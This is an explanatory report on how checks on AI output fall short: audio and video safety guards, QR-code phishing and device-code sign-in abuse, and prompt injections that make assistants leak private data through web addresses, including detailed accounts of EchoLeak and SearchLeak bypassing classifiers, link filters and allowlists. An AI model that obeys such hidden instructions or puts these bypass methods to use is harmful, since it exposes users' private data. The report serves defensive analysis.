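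GPT-Live-1.1 replaced this version in ChatGPT's voice feature for Plus and Pro subscribers on 15 October 2026, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI lists a separate system card for the new version.

GPT-Live, the newer model, also makes it harder to know which safeguards apply, because it can hand complicated work to another model and speak the result. In ChatGPT, that work receives the safeguards of the OpenAI model that did it. Developers who build GPT-Live-1.1 into their own apps can choose the other model themselves, so the quality of the safeguards depends on which model they pick. If the result comes back as text, developers have a good opportunity to check it before the voice model reads it aloud.

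### Guards that take in sound

A guard that processes audio directly could in principle pick up tone, background noise and the identity of a voice. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained two such guards on more than 210,000 samples of text, images, video and audio. Each sample was labelled safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones were also labelled with the kind of violation. Larger models wrote an explanation of each label, and the guards learned to produce both the label and the explanation.

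The other Zhu and colleagues also trained their guard, GuardReasoner-Omni, on explanations that larger models wrote. They then trained it further on borderline cases, where it reached different verdicts on repeated attempts. They rewarded correct answers and penalised long explanations when the verdicts were already right.

Both papers report F1, a score that combines the detection rate with precision and reaches 100 only when both are perfect. The results for the seven-billion-parameter versions vary enormously between tests:

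| Audio test | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| MuTox: recordings of people speaking, some of it toxic | 43.7 | 45.4 |
| WildGuardMix read out by a synthetic voice | 87.8 | not tested |
| Nemotron audio safety set | not tested | 80.3 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | not tested | 99.95 |
| AdvBench with audio | not tested | 100 |

An F1 of 44 is poor. A guard would score that if, for example, it caught 44% of the toxic recordings and 44% of its alarms were correct. Both guards beat the general-purpose models they were compared with on MuTox, so the problem seems to be a hard test rather than a fault in one guard. GuardReasoner-Omni's training data even included MuTox material.

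The perfect score on AdvBench doesn't show that the guard can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because AdvBench consists of harmful requests and a guard that flagged everything would also score 100. The synthetic readings of WildGuardMix do include harmless items, but all the harm is in the wording and the voice is presumably clear, whereas people in real recordings mumble, joke and insult each other affectionately.

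An experiment in OmniGuard raises doubts about how much these guards use the sound itself. It tested versions of the guard that each left out one kind of training material. The version trained without audio scored 65.1 on the audio tests, while the versions trained on audio averaged 64.6. OmniGuard attributes this to the version trained without text, which did worse on the synthetic readings and lowered the average. So for these tests, training on written text seems to matter at least as much as training on sound. That would make sense if the guard mostly recognises harmful words, in which case it may miss some of the same things a transcript does.

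An exit check has to judge speech that a model generates, and neither guard's audio results measure this. OmniGuard's tests use recordings of people and text test items converted to speech, but no replies from a talking model. GuardReasoner-Omni has a set of tests for harmful replies, including two from audio datasets, where it averages 87.8. But its paper lists the material for those tests as text, so a guard can score well there by reading a written reply to a spoken question.

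Speed is another obstacle. GuardReasoner-Omni produces about 177 tokens for each verdict, most of them reasoning, even after a penalty on long explanations cut the length from about 280. At 100 tokens a second, each verdict takes nearly two seconds, during which a voice model would say another four or five words.

### Pictures and sound together

A video can be harmful even when its pictures and spoken words are harmless separately. For example, a clip might show a real courier's van while a voice asks for a £2 release fee. A check on individual frames would find only a van, and a check on the transcript would find only a fee notice that names no company. A viewer, however, would conclude that this courier wants money. OpenAI's check on Sora 2, which examines frames and a transcript, would need to combine the two to detect the impersonation.

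In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested four generators that make video with sound. They wrote 11,024 harmful requests, each combining at least two of text, images, audio and video. In some, every part was harmless by itself. Seedance 2.0, a commercial service with its own safeguards, produced the intended harmful result for 34% of them, and the open model LTX-2 did so for 92%.

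The evidence most relevant to output monitors comes from the team's failed attempt to have three AI models judge the finished videos. All three models agreed on only 62.29% of the videos, and people who inspected the results found that the models had missed harm that arose from picture and sound together. Three human experts then judged all 32,592 videos and all agreed on 96.26%, so vague definitions of harm alone can't explain the models' disagreement. Stronger models might do better, since two of the three were "Flash" models and the third was a "Lite" model, types that companies usually build for speed.

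Jiang and colleagues also tested guards, but only on the requests. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 71.5% of the harmful ones. Its detection rate fell from 73% to 56% when the team surrounded the same harmful component with harmless material. The team's own guard, PerceptGuard, caught 86.1% and raised false alarms on 8.55% of 550 harmless requests, compared with 24% for GuardReasoner-Omni. PerceptGuard also classifies requests without writing out its reasoning first, which would help with live speech. Nobody has yet shown that it can classify a finished soundtrack equally well.

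### On a telephone call

Since September 2026, outside developers have been able to build GPT-Live-1 into their own voice apps, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). If such an app makes a phone call, checks on OpenAI's side can act only while the model is producing the speech. They no longer apply if someone saves the audio and plays it over the phone the next day, or if a human caller reads out a script that a chatbot wrote.

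The telephone network carries the sound without putting it through a text filter. Phone companies block suspicious calls mainly by checking the number and the calling pattern, which they can do before anyone speaks. The words may first be checked on the receiving phone.

Google's scam detection for Android looks for patterns typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee demanding an urgent transfer. This can catch a human scammer reading a script, which a synthetic-voice detector would miss. Synthetic-voice detection may also work less well after audio is replayed. OpenAI has added a SynthID watermark to supported GPT-Live audio, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). The watermark identifies where a recording came from, but that doesn't establish fraud, because many AI-made calls are legitimate, such as appointment reminders.

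A phone also has more time to detect a scam than an exit check does. That would help little with a ten-second message, but many scam calls last several minutes while the caller builds trust, so a warning can come late in the call and still arrive before the payment.

Google doesn't appear to have published a detection rate or a false alarm rate for these call warnings. Without those rates, it is hard to judge whether the warnings are useful enough to justify having software analyse a private conversation as it happens. Google limits the intrusion by doing the analysis on the phone, and says that it doesn't store the audio or send it to its servers. The phone's owner decides for both people whether to use the feature. The phone beeps to let the other person know it is running, but a doctor calling from an unfamiliar number, for example, may not know what the beep means.

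Processing calls on the phone also explains some of the gaps in coverage, since the model has to fit on the handset. If Google processed calls on its servers, it could presumably support older phones and use a larger model, but it would have to receive the audio of people's calls.

### When another machine is listening

Sometimes a device in the same room picks up spoken words. In April 2017, Burger King broadcast a television advertisement in which an actor said "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers in viewers' living rooms then read out the Wikipedia entry for the burger. Google stopped its speakers from reacting to the advertisement within hours.

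An actor spoke those words, so this isn't evidence about AI output, but a synthetic voice could activate a smart speaker in the same way. A question about a hamburger contains nothing for a text classifier to block. The effect depended on a device the advertiser didn't own and whose owner had left the microphone on.

The maker of the listening device is better placed to prevent this. It can require a familiar voice before the device carries out sensitive commands, or ask for confirmation on a phone. It can also make the device ignore sound that matches a known recording, which works for an advertisement that millions of people hear in the same form. But a voice model can say the same sentence slightly differently every time, so there may be no fixed recording to match.

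## QR codes that move a person to another device

People can't read a QR code by eye, though they can hear the words that activate a smart speaker in the same room. Someone who scans a code on a parcel notice finds out where it leads only when the phone shows the address or opens the page.

### What the squares store

A QR code stores a short string of characters, usually a web address, as a grid of dark and light squares that stand for ones and zeros. To read it, software first finds the three large squares in the corners, which show the code's position and orientation. It then reads the code's settings from a few small squares near those corners. One setting identifies the mask, a regular pattern of squares that the generator flipped to break up large blank areas. The software flips those squares back and converts the result into characters.

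The grid comes in 40 sizes, called versions, from 21 by 21 squares to 177 by 177. The address in the parcel notice, "https://parcel-fee.example", has 26 characters. With moderate error correction it just fits version 2, which is 25 by 25. With the strongest error correction it needs version 4, which is 33 by 33, because more of the grid holds spare information.

A straight line shows how the spare information works. Two points define a line, but suppose a sender transmits the heights of five. If a smudge changes one height, the other four still lie on a line, so the receiver can find the wrong one and correct it. QR codes use the same idea with more complicated curves, and with bytes instead of heights. Correcting each wrong byte takes two spare ones. The smallest QR code at the strongest setting has 26 bytes, of which 9 carry data and 17 are spare, so the software can repair up to 8 wrong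 bytes, or about 31%. At the weakest setting, it can repair about 7%.

Designers use a QR code's allowance for damage to add decoration. Akram, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *ALFA*, studied codes with coloured dots, rounded shapes and logos. A logo in the middle covers some of the squares, and the phone repairs them as if they were damaged. That leaves less of the allowance for a crease or a bad print.

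Error correction also makes a QR code easier to convert back into text than a picture of words or a recording of speech. OCR may return a misspelled word, but a QR reader almost always returns either the exact address or nothing. *QRNet* (Harb, Trad and Chehab, 2026) describes a test in which ordinary decoding software read 29,989 of 30,000 clean images.

### A hidden address and a change of device

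A text filter misses the address in a QR code, and adding OCR doesn't help because OCR recognizes letters. The filter needs a QR decoder, and it has to find the code first, which may require opening an attachment and converting each page to an image.

The second gap opens when the person scans the code. Suppose an employee reads the parcel notice on a work laptop. A normal link would open in the laptop's browser, where the employer may block known phishing sites and log visits. But she scans the code with her own phone, which loads the page over a mobile network, where the employer's checks don't apply. Microsoft describes attackers exploiting both the limits of text-based scanning and the use of phones that employers don't manage.

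A decoder in the mail system closes the first gap, and if it recognises the address as harmful, it also prevents the second, because the message never reaches the employee. But it has to judge the address correctly at delivery. Many companies rewrite the links in incoming email so that every click passes through a checking service, which can block a page that turned malicious after the message arrived. A phone that scans a QR code bypasses this service and goes straight to the original address, unless the mail system also redraws the code with the rewritten link.

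When a QR code is on a sticker, only the phone that scans it can check it. For example, the camera app may display the address before opening it, or the browser may warn about known phishing sites.

### A spike in the spring of 2026

Microsoft's counts of QR phishing in email rose and fell sharply in the first half of 2026. The February and May totals below are calculated from the monthly percentage changes Microsoft published.

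| Month | Attacks detected | Share in PDF files | Share in Word files |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 7.6 million | 65% | 31% |
| February | about 12.1 million | not given | not given |
| March | 18.7 million | 70% | 24% |
| April | 17.4 million | 79% | about 20% |
| May | about 10.7 million | 59% | 38% |
| June | 8.3 million | 58% | 40% |

By June, almost all the codes were inside attachments. Codes in the body of an email had jumped to 5% of the total in March, then nearly disappeared. A filter that decoded only images in the body would have missed almost all of June's codes.

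Microsoft attributes much of the fall to action against Tycoon2FA, a service that rents out ready-made phishing pages. These pages sit between the victim and the real sign-in service, which lets criminals get past many kinds of two-step sign-in. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit worked with Europol and industry partners to disrupt Tycoon2FA in early March. Phishing messages of all kinds linked to it fell from a monthly average of 15.1 million in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June.

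The takedown probably explains only part of the fall in QR phishing. Tycoon2FA was behind 20% of QR campaigns in March and 14% in June. If its share of messages was similar to its share of campaigns, attacks linked to the service fell by about 2.6 million between those months, while all other QR attacks fell by about 7.8 million. QR phishing also grew by 55% in March, the month of the takedown. The disruption may have had indirect effects, such as making customers of rival services more cautious, but the end of a few large campaigns would produce the same decline.

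Microsoft can count only the attacks it detects. If criminals send 10 million QR codes one month and a filter detects 80% of them, then send 12 million the next month in a format where it detects only 60%, the count falls from 8 million to 7.2 million even though attacks rose. The published figures don't include a detection rate, so readers can't rule this out.

According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), published on 5 November, QR phishing continued to fall between July and September, even though email phishing as a whole rose sharply at the end of that period. So the drop seems to be specific to QR codes.

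Estimates of how much phishing uses QR codes vary widely. WeLiveSecurity's *How QR-code phishing can slip past corporate security measures* (2026), published by the security company ESET, reports that 11% of all phishing emails in the first half of the year contained malicious QR codes. Microsoft's monthly figures for the same period add up to about 75 million QR attacks out of roughly 15.9 billion phishing threats, or about 0.5%. The companies have different customers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. Microsoft's total may include a lot of crude bulk phishing that ESET blocks earlier or doesn't count. The trend within one company's figures is more informative than a comparison between the two.

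### Automation with or without AI

None of these counts separate AI-made attacks from the rest. The closest documented case is a campaign against mainly Australian organisations that began in April 2026 and was still running in late June. Talos, the security research arm of the network company Cisco, describes "auto-generated, victim-tailored PDF documents" with QR codes leading to fake Microsoft 365 sign-in pages. When a victim entered a password, the attackers used that person's account to send more phishing emails to colleagues and outside contacts.

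Talos doesn't say that AI generated the documents, and personalising them wouldn't require AI. A program can insert a name, a company and a code into a template. Microsoft documented a June campaign, without QR codes, in which a Python script filled in each message with details such as an executive's name. The campaign reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Making the QR code is even easier, and WeLiveSecurity notes that many phishing kits have a QR generator built in.

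Language models could contribute more to the wording around the code. Akram and colleagues write that these models have made QR phishing more persuasive, but give no figures. The wording also matters less than in an ordinary scam email, because a message with a code can be very short and leave little room for the spelling mistakes that used to give scams away.

If an AI assistant makes the QR code itself, a text monitor can usually check the web address before it is encoded, because the address normally appears in the user's request or in the program the assistant writes to draw the code. If the assistant writes only the letter and someone adds the code later, the address never passes through the AI company's system. The monitor then has much less to check, and honest couriers also use sentences like "Scan the code to confirm your delivery".

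### What people notice

A QR code also hides information that a careful reader might have used. In a 2025 study of 1,876 people by Kowalewski and colleagues, summarised by Harb and colleagues, only 13% of participants recognised fraudulent payment requests in QR form, compared with 46% when they saw the same information in readable text.

The 33-point difference is large, but more than half the participants missed the fraud even when they could read the details. Showing the address on the phone before the page opens should therefore help some people but leave many unprotected. The study measured whether people recognised fraud in payment requests, and employees who receive a suspicious sign-in email may behave differently.

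An earlier study by Sharevski and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour. Trad and Chehab (2025) report in *Detecting Quishing Attacks with Machine Learning Techniques Through QR Code Analysis* ("quishing" is QR phishing) that 67% of the study's 173 participants were willing to use their social media logins in a deceptive sign-up for a COVID-19 digital passport. Their summary gives no rate for people who received the same offer as a normal link, so it isn't clear how much of the 67% was due to the QR code and how much to the convenience of logging in with an existing account.

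### Checking the address

The most direct defence is to decode the QR code and treat the result like any other link, as Microsoft's mail filter does. ESET's email scanner does the same for codes in most file types, and flags or deletes the message if the address is harmful. WeLiveSecurity gives no detection rate for ESET's scanner.

Akram and colleagues tested six phone apps that scan a code and check its address. They gave each app ten phishing codes and ten legitimate ones, all decorated. One app recognised all ten phishing codes, but the other five recognised only two to five each. Across the 60 checks on phishing codes, the apps were right 29 times, declared the code safe 19 times and produced no result 12 times. No app wrongly flagged a legitimate code.

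The test was very small, with only ten codes of each kind. The addresses also came from an existing collection, so some of the phishing pages may have gone offline before the test, in which case a checker that needs to inspect the live page would have found nothing. Still, the difference between the best app and the rest suggests that apps that check the address vary widely in quality.

Those results combine two kinds of failure. An app may fail to decode the code, or it may decode the code correctly but have no record that the address is malicious. A better decoder solves only the first problem. Filters also have the second problem with ordinary links, especially new ones. A scanner may open the page to learn more, but Microsoft describes attackers putting a CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit only humans, in front of the phishing page, which may block an automated scanner.

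Organisations can also block or flag emails that contain QR codes without judging where the codes lead. Cisco Talos recommends doing this for codes in PDF attachments. That policy would have covered 79% of the attacks Microsoft counted in April but only 58% in June, because many more of the codes were in Word files by then. A policy covering both formats would have reached about 98% in June. But event tickets and some invoices also arrive as PDFs with QR codes, so blocking them all would stop many legitimate emails. A warning label would inconvenience recipients less, but they could ignore it more easily.

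### Judging the pattern without decoding it

Several research teams have trained classifiers to recognise phishing QR codes from their appearance alone. QRNet, a neural network that Harb and colleagues built, is the largest such attempt. It first learned to compress and redraw pictures of codes without labels showing which were harmful. The team then trained it to separate phishing codes from harmless ones. The dataset had 1,005,738 codes, and on the 150,861 set aside for testing, QRNet caught 90.0% of the phishing codes. Its false alarm rate works out at about 8.7%.

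The QR standard determines every square from the address and the QR settings, including the spare bytes for error correction, so the picture can't contain any sign of bad intent that isn't already in the address or the settings. Trad and Chehab make a similar point about their own classifier. They say that QR codes don't "visually encode malicious intent" and that the models learn regularities in how different kinds of address turn into squares.

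One likely regularity in QRNet's dataset is that the phishing addresses were shorter on the whole than the harmless ones. The most common image size was 198 pixels across for phishing codes and 222 for harmless ones, which fits version 2 and version 3 codes, respectively, drawn at six pixels per square with the usual margin. The team scaled all the images to the same size before training, but a version 3 code still has more and smaller squares. When the researchers retrained QRNet to identify the version, it was right 99.5% of the time.

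QRNet may also have learned to decode part of the address. The researchers used five methods to map which areas of a code most influenced its output, and those areas were mainly on the right. The QR standard fills a code with data from the bottom right corner leftwards, so in an ordinary web link that corner holds the character count and then the beginning of the address. The mask disguises these squares, but a retrained QRNet could identify the mask with 98% accuracy. The researchers don't draw this conclusion, and the heat maps alone can't prove it.

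Trad and Chehab removed the most obvious clue to an address's length by making all 9,987 of their codes 69 squares across. Their best model still caught about 80% of phishing codes, with a false alarm rate of about 15%. But a fixed size doesn't completely hide the length, because the generator fills unused space with a standard sequence of bytes. A short address leaves a long stretch of this filler, which a classifier can learn to recognise.

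If the classifiers partly rely on the address encoded in the image, a filter might as well decode the QR code. Decoding only produces a line of text, which a program can analyse without contacting the site. Trad and Chehab argue that extracting the content could expose people or security systems to something malicious, which is a good reason not to open the page. Their other argument, which is stronger in principle, is that QR codes can also hold Wi-Fi passwords, payment instructions and contact details, which a link checker isn't designed to assess. However, their dataset contained only web addresses, so their results don't show whether the method works on other kinds of content.

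Harb and colleagues compared QRNet with twelve other models, all of which also classified images of QR codes. QRNet did best, correctly classifying 90.5% of the full test set, while one of the others reached 88.2%. These results show that QRNet classifies images of codes well, but not that a filter should use the images instead of the decoded addresses. A more useful test would compare QRNet with a classifier that reads the decoded addresses of the same codes.

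The regularities can also change, because phishing services often change their addresses. Microsoft saw Tycoon2FA move towards domain endings such as .digital and .business early in 2026, then to .ru after the takedown. A classifier that had learned the old endings from the codes' squares might need retraining within months. All the codes in QRNet's main dataset came from lists of addresses, none from actual phishing emails.

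QRNet remained accurate on a second collection of 200,000 codes, classifying 92.4% correctly without further training. Training it on part of that collection raised its accuracy to 94.1% on 30,000 codes kept for testing. The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, which dropped from 1,494 to 566. The extra training made the filter worse at catching attacks, with missed phishing codes rising from 843 to 1,194, but it might still suit an office that receives many legitimate codes.

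Blur is a more serious weakness. Strong blur made QRNet classify every code as malicious. Halving the resolution and enlarging the picture again had almost the same effect, with detection and false alarm rates both about 100%. A phone has to scan codes at an angle, in bad light or from a crumpled page, so a detector that depends on sharp edges may be better suited to clean images in an email.

### Decorated codes

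Akram and colleagues designed ALFA for QR codes whose colours and odd shapes confuse a classifier trained on plain black and white ones. The program converts the decorated code into a grid of ones and zeros and repairs the fixed patterns, whose correct form is known in advance. It then takes 24 measurements of the grid and feeds them to a model trained on 400,000 plain codes.

The team tested ALFA on 50 phishing and 50 legitimate codes from 11 public generators. It flagged 44 of the phishing codes, passed 3 as safe and couldn't process the other 3. The paper gives the miss rate as "0.06%", but 3 out of 50 is 6%, and counting the 3 codes ALFA couldn't process raises it to 12%. ALFA also wrongly flagged 27 of the 50 legitimate codes. Without the repair step, it would have wrongly flagged 34 of them.

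| Method | Test | Phishing codes flagged | Legitimate codes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six address-checking apps | 10 phishing and 10 legitimate, decorated | 2 to 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ALFA phone app | 10 phishing and 10 legitimate, decorated | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| ALFA | 50 phishing and 50 legitimate, decorated | 44 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Trad and Chehab's best model | about 2,000, plain | 80% | about 15% |
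| QRNet | 150,861, plain | 90% | about 8.7% |

ALFA's phone app caught more phishing codes than five of the six address-checking apps, but it also warns about roughly four in ten harmless codes, such as restaurant menus, so users will soon stop paying attention to it. The comparison slightly favours ALFA, because the team used only codes that its software library could locate in the picture.

Because decorated codes are hard to locate, a more practical improvement would be to give mail filters a decoder as good as the one on the recipient's phone. Akram and colleagues tried three common libraries, and each found some of the codes but not others. Phones are often good at reading such codes, because people expect to be able to scan them on posters and packaging. A filter with a weaker decoder will let through codes that the recipient can scan. If its decoder matched the phone's, the filter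 would have few dangerous codes left to judge by appearance.

### Signing in on one device with another

Some QR codes move a person between devices for a good reason. A television with no keyboard may show a code that the owner scans with a phone. The phone opens the streaming company's real sign-in page, the owner signs in and approves the request, and the company gives the television access to the account.

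In the basic version of this process, nothing confirms that the phone and the television are in the same room. A criminal can start a sign-in on a computer elsewhere and send the code to a victim. If the victim approves the request, the criminal's computer gets access. Decoding the QR code and checking its address doesn't expose the fraud, because the address belongs to the real company.

Cisco Talos found a phishing service called ARToken that abuses this kind of sign-in to take over Microsoft 365 accounts without stealing a password. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft described such attacks as an emerging technique that hadn't reached the scale of QR phishing. The victim can either type in a short code from an email or scan a QR code, which saves the typing.

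The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, addressed this risk in its 2019 standard for signing in on devices with limited keyboards. The standard recommends telling users that they are giving a device access, asking them to confirm that they have the device with them, and using codes that expire fairly soon. Later IETF guidance advises developers to avoid cross-device sign-in when people could sign in on the device they are already using, and to prefer methods that check whether the two devices are close together.

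The warnings work only if people read them, and a victim who expects to confirm a parcel delivery may press "approve" out of habit. Quick expiry limits how long a forwarded code works, but doesn't protect someone who responds at once. A nearness check is stronger because it doesn't require the person to notice anything.

Passkeys include such a check when people use them across devices. A passkey is a secret key, stored on a phone for example, that proves the owner's identity to one website. To use it on a laptop, the owner scans a QR code on the laptop's screen with the phone. The code contains a new secret, which the phone uses to prepare a short Bluetooth broadcast. The laptop must receive that broadcast before the two devices can set up an encrypted connection over the internet. The phone then asks the owner for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN and signs the website's request.

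Forwarding the code to a victim in another city fails because Bluetooth reaches only a short distance, so the criminal's computer never receives the signal from the victim's phone. The check works even if the victim believes the message completely. It could still fail against a criminal who is nearby or has a receiver near the victim. It also requires Bluetooth on both devices, and if a company offers a weaker method to people without Bluetooth, criminals can use that method too.

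A passkey doesn't necessarily protect someone against the television-style attack, because the victim may use it correctly on the company's real website and then approve access for the criminal's computer. Any nearness check covers only the victim's own devices. Talos therefore recommends both phishing-resistant sign-in, such as passkeys, and monitoring of sign-ins that use device codes. An organisation that doesn't need device codes can switch them off.

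## Links that an app opens by itself

Some apps open web addresses without a click from the user, including addresses that an AI assistant wrote. A chat window loads the images in an answer so that it can display them. A messaging service may fetch a linked page to build a link preview, the small card with a title and a thumbnail.

### What a request gives away

In the address "parcel-fee.example/status?ref=48213", the part before the slash identifies the site. The rest specifies what the site should return and can contain almost any text. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so anyone who opens an address also sends its full text to the site's owner.

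This is a convenient way for a courier to look up a parcel. It becomes a risk when an assistant can read someone's private email, because a prompt injection could make the assistant write a URL that contains private information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) calls this URL-based data exfiltration, the theft of data through a web address. OpenAI says the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background.

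A classifier that checks the model's output text is poorly suited to detecting these links. If a user asks for a summary of her inbox, the answer should contain details from her email, and the link's address isn't abusive or dangerous to read. The harm comes when a program requests the address, and whether that happens depends on an app that the AI company may not run.

### The same message with previews off and on

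Suppose Maria uses a messaging app to ask her AI assistant what is in her inbox. One email contains hidden instructions. The assistant replies: "Your parcel is waiting. Details: parcel-fee.example/status?note=surgery-on-tuesday". The last three words come from a private message her hospital sent her.

When link previews are off, the app displays this reply as text, and the site's owner learns nothing unless Maria opens the link. She may notice the link's odd ending and delete the message instead.

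If link previews are on, the messaging service requests the whole address as soon as the reply arrives. The site's log then contains "surgery-on-tuesday", and deleting the message won't remove that entry. Maria may see only an ordinary preview card with a picture of a van.

The reply is identical in both cases, so an exit check that reads only the reply must give the same result. It could block every unfamiliar address with extra text at the end, but that would also block genuine tracking links. Monitoring on Maria's phone may not help either, because the messaging company's servers often make the request.

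*Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, published in February 2026 by the security company PromptArmor, describes a test with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can instruct through apps such as Slack and Telegram. In the default Telegram configuration, the preview request sent private data to a test site without a click. In one example, the site's log contained a name and an API key, which is a kind of password for programs. When PromptArmor turned off link previews in OpenClaw's settings and repeated the test, the data no longer arrived.

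PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but this result is fairly convincing because only one setting changed between the two runs and anyone can repeat the test on the company's public test page. The evidence concerns AI-written messages, but it comes from a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often criminals use this method or how often an agent would obey the hidden instructions. PromptArmor believes many other agents have the same problem, and its test page collects reports from users. However, people who choose to test their agents are unlikely to be a representative sample.

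PromptArmor argues that messaging companies should let developers control previews, and that agent developers should use that control or offer it to their users. It would also like messaging apps to allow separate settings for each chat or channel, so that Maria could turn previews off for her assistant and keep them for her friends. She would lose very little, since few people need a thumbnail from their own assistant. Separate settings would work less well in an office where an agent can post in dozens of channels, because someone would have to know which ones to change.

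Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI security, reported that an app posting to Slack can turn off link previews for individual messages. This solves the office problem if the agent's developer remembers to do it. It presumably doesn't help if a colleague copies the agent's reply into another channel, because Slack would treat that as a new message from a person.

### EchoLeak

The same kind of request can start inside an AI company's own product. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read the email and files a worker has access to. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found a flaw they named EchoLeak, which let an outsider make Copilot leak confidential information by sending the worker one email. The leak could happen when the worker asked Copilot an ordinary question that led it to retrieve the email, even if the worker hadn't opened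 the email or clicked anything.

Copilot had several checks that should have prevented this. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe what three of them missed.

The first was a classifier that looked for prompt injection in incoming text. It could catch a blunt command to ignore previous instructions, but it missed an email that read like a normal office request to a human colleague.

The second was a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the common way to write a link in the formatting language Copilot used, but not another way that the display also accepted.

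The third was a content security policy, which limits the sites from which a browser may load a page's material. It blocked unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft service that could fetch addresses elsewhere on request. The browser contacted only this approved service, which then contacted the attacker's site.

All three checks worked on the cases their designers had in mind. The last two failed because another program handled the output differently than the check did. The link filter and the display used different rules for what counted as a link, and the browser's policy covered the first site to receive the request but not the next one.

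EchoLeak also shows why adding more checks may help less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If each of three checks missed a random 10% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand would pass all three. But an attacker who can study the checks can look for a gap in each, combine the gaps in one attack, and reuse it until the company fixes one of the gaps.

The people who found the gaps reported them privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

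Nobody is known to have stolen customer data through EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate the case when they call it the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a working AI product. There were also earlier demonstrations. The security researcher Johann Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he reported similar leaks, also without a click, to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft responded that May by restricting which images its Bing chatbot could load. EchoLeak is perhaps more interesting because it got around the same type of restriction two years later.

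### A check that ran too late

Microsoft (2025) described its defences against prompt injection in July of that year, shortly after the EchoLeak announcement. One was "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods", which means fixed rules that don't depend on an AI model's judgement. Such rules are reliable against methods that are already known. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed another way to extract data from Copilot.

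Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot's search feature for businesses. The victim had to click one link, but it led to a real Microsoft site, so ordinary link filters were unlikely to block it. Copilot would then search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Varonis sells data security products, but Microsoft itself rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

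Copilot had a check that converted the code for images in its answers into plain text, which a browser displays without acting on it. However, the check ran only after Copilot had finished writing, while the browser processed each part of the streamed answer as it arrived. If an answer took ten seconds to write and the image came after three, the browser would request the image at three seconds, and the check would convert it to text at ten.

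A tester who examined only finished answers would have found nothing wrong, because the final text was safe. The request had already gone.

A late verdict is more harmful here than for the text and speech guards described earlier, because a network request can't be recalled. A single address may also contain everything the attacker wanted, such as a security code from an email's subject line.

Varonis recommends cleaning the output when it is displayed. If the answer is streamed, every piece has to go through the check before it reaches the browser. A piece may end halfway through the code for an image, so the check would need to hold that code back until the rest arrives. The delay should be small, since most of the answer is ordinary prose that can go straight through.

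Like EchoLeak, SearchLeak got past the list of approved sites. It used Bing, an approved site with a feature that fetches an image from any address a user supplies. Removing one risky service from a list evidently doesn't guarantee that the others are safe.

### Why trusted sites are hard to list

Other companies besides Microsoft have had this problem, and Willison has collected several cases on his blog. The email app Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts online forms, which can store whatever text they receive. Salesforce, which makes business software, had approved a domain and then let its registration expire, so researchers could buy it. The default list of allowed sites in Google's programming tool Antigravity included one designed to record incoming requests.

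In all of these cases, the list was based on who owned a site, when it should have been based on who could read the data sent there. A reputable company may own a site and still let strangers read that data. A site's owner can also change after the site is approved.

OpenAI gives two further reasons for judging such lists too weak. Many legitimate sites use redirects, which forward a visitor to a different address, so a check on the first address may miss the real destination. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, because people visit far more than a few well-known sites. OpenAI worries that users will get used to clicking through these warnings without thinking.

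### OpenAI's public-address rule

The rule that OpenAI described on 28 January 2026 applies to the exact web address rather than the whole site. OpenAI uses a crawler, a program that explores public web pages much as a search engine does, and keeps an index of the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Before ChatGPT automatically fetches an address, the system checks whether that exact address is in the index.

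If there is a match, ChatGPT can load the page or image. Otherwise, the system treats the address as unverified. It then either tells the agent to try a different website, or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation and waits for the user to decide.

The address ending in "surgery-on-tuesday" would fail this test because it didn't exist until Maria's assistant wrote it, so an independent crawler couldn't have recorded it. The system can stop the request without classifying hospital appointments as private or detecting the hidden instructions in one of Maria's emails.

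Checking the address has a considerable advantage over trying to recognise the attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because spotting them is like spotting a lie without knowing the background. One example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, was an email that looked like routine correspondence about a company restructuring. It worked half the time in testing with one particular user request. OpenAI says that the model refuses to pass on the information in most of the cases it knows of, and that the address check is for cases where the model is fooled. The same check covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research tool.

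OpenAI doesn't say in its two posts how often the rule stops a harmless request. It probably does so most often with addresses that are unique to one person, such as a courier's tracking link or an invitation to a private document, because these won't be in a public index. Someone who gets a warning for every parcel may learn to ignore the warnings, which is the problem OpenAI wanted to avoid by not using a strict list.

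The guarantee is also narrow. OpenAI aims to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It doesn't promise that the page is accurate, that it contains no harmful instructions, or that it won't trick the user. The rule doesn't apply to other companies' software either. If Maria's assistant used an OpenAI model but replied through Telegram, Telegram's servers would build the preview without checking OpenAI's index.

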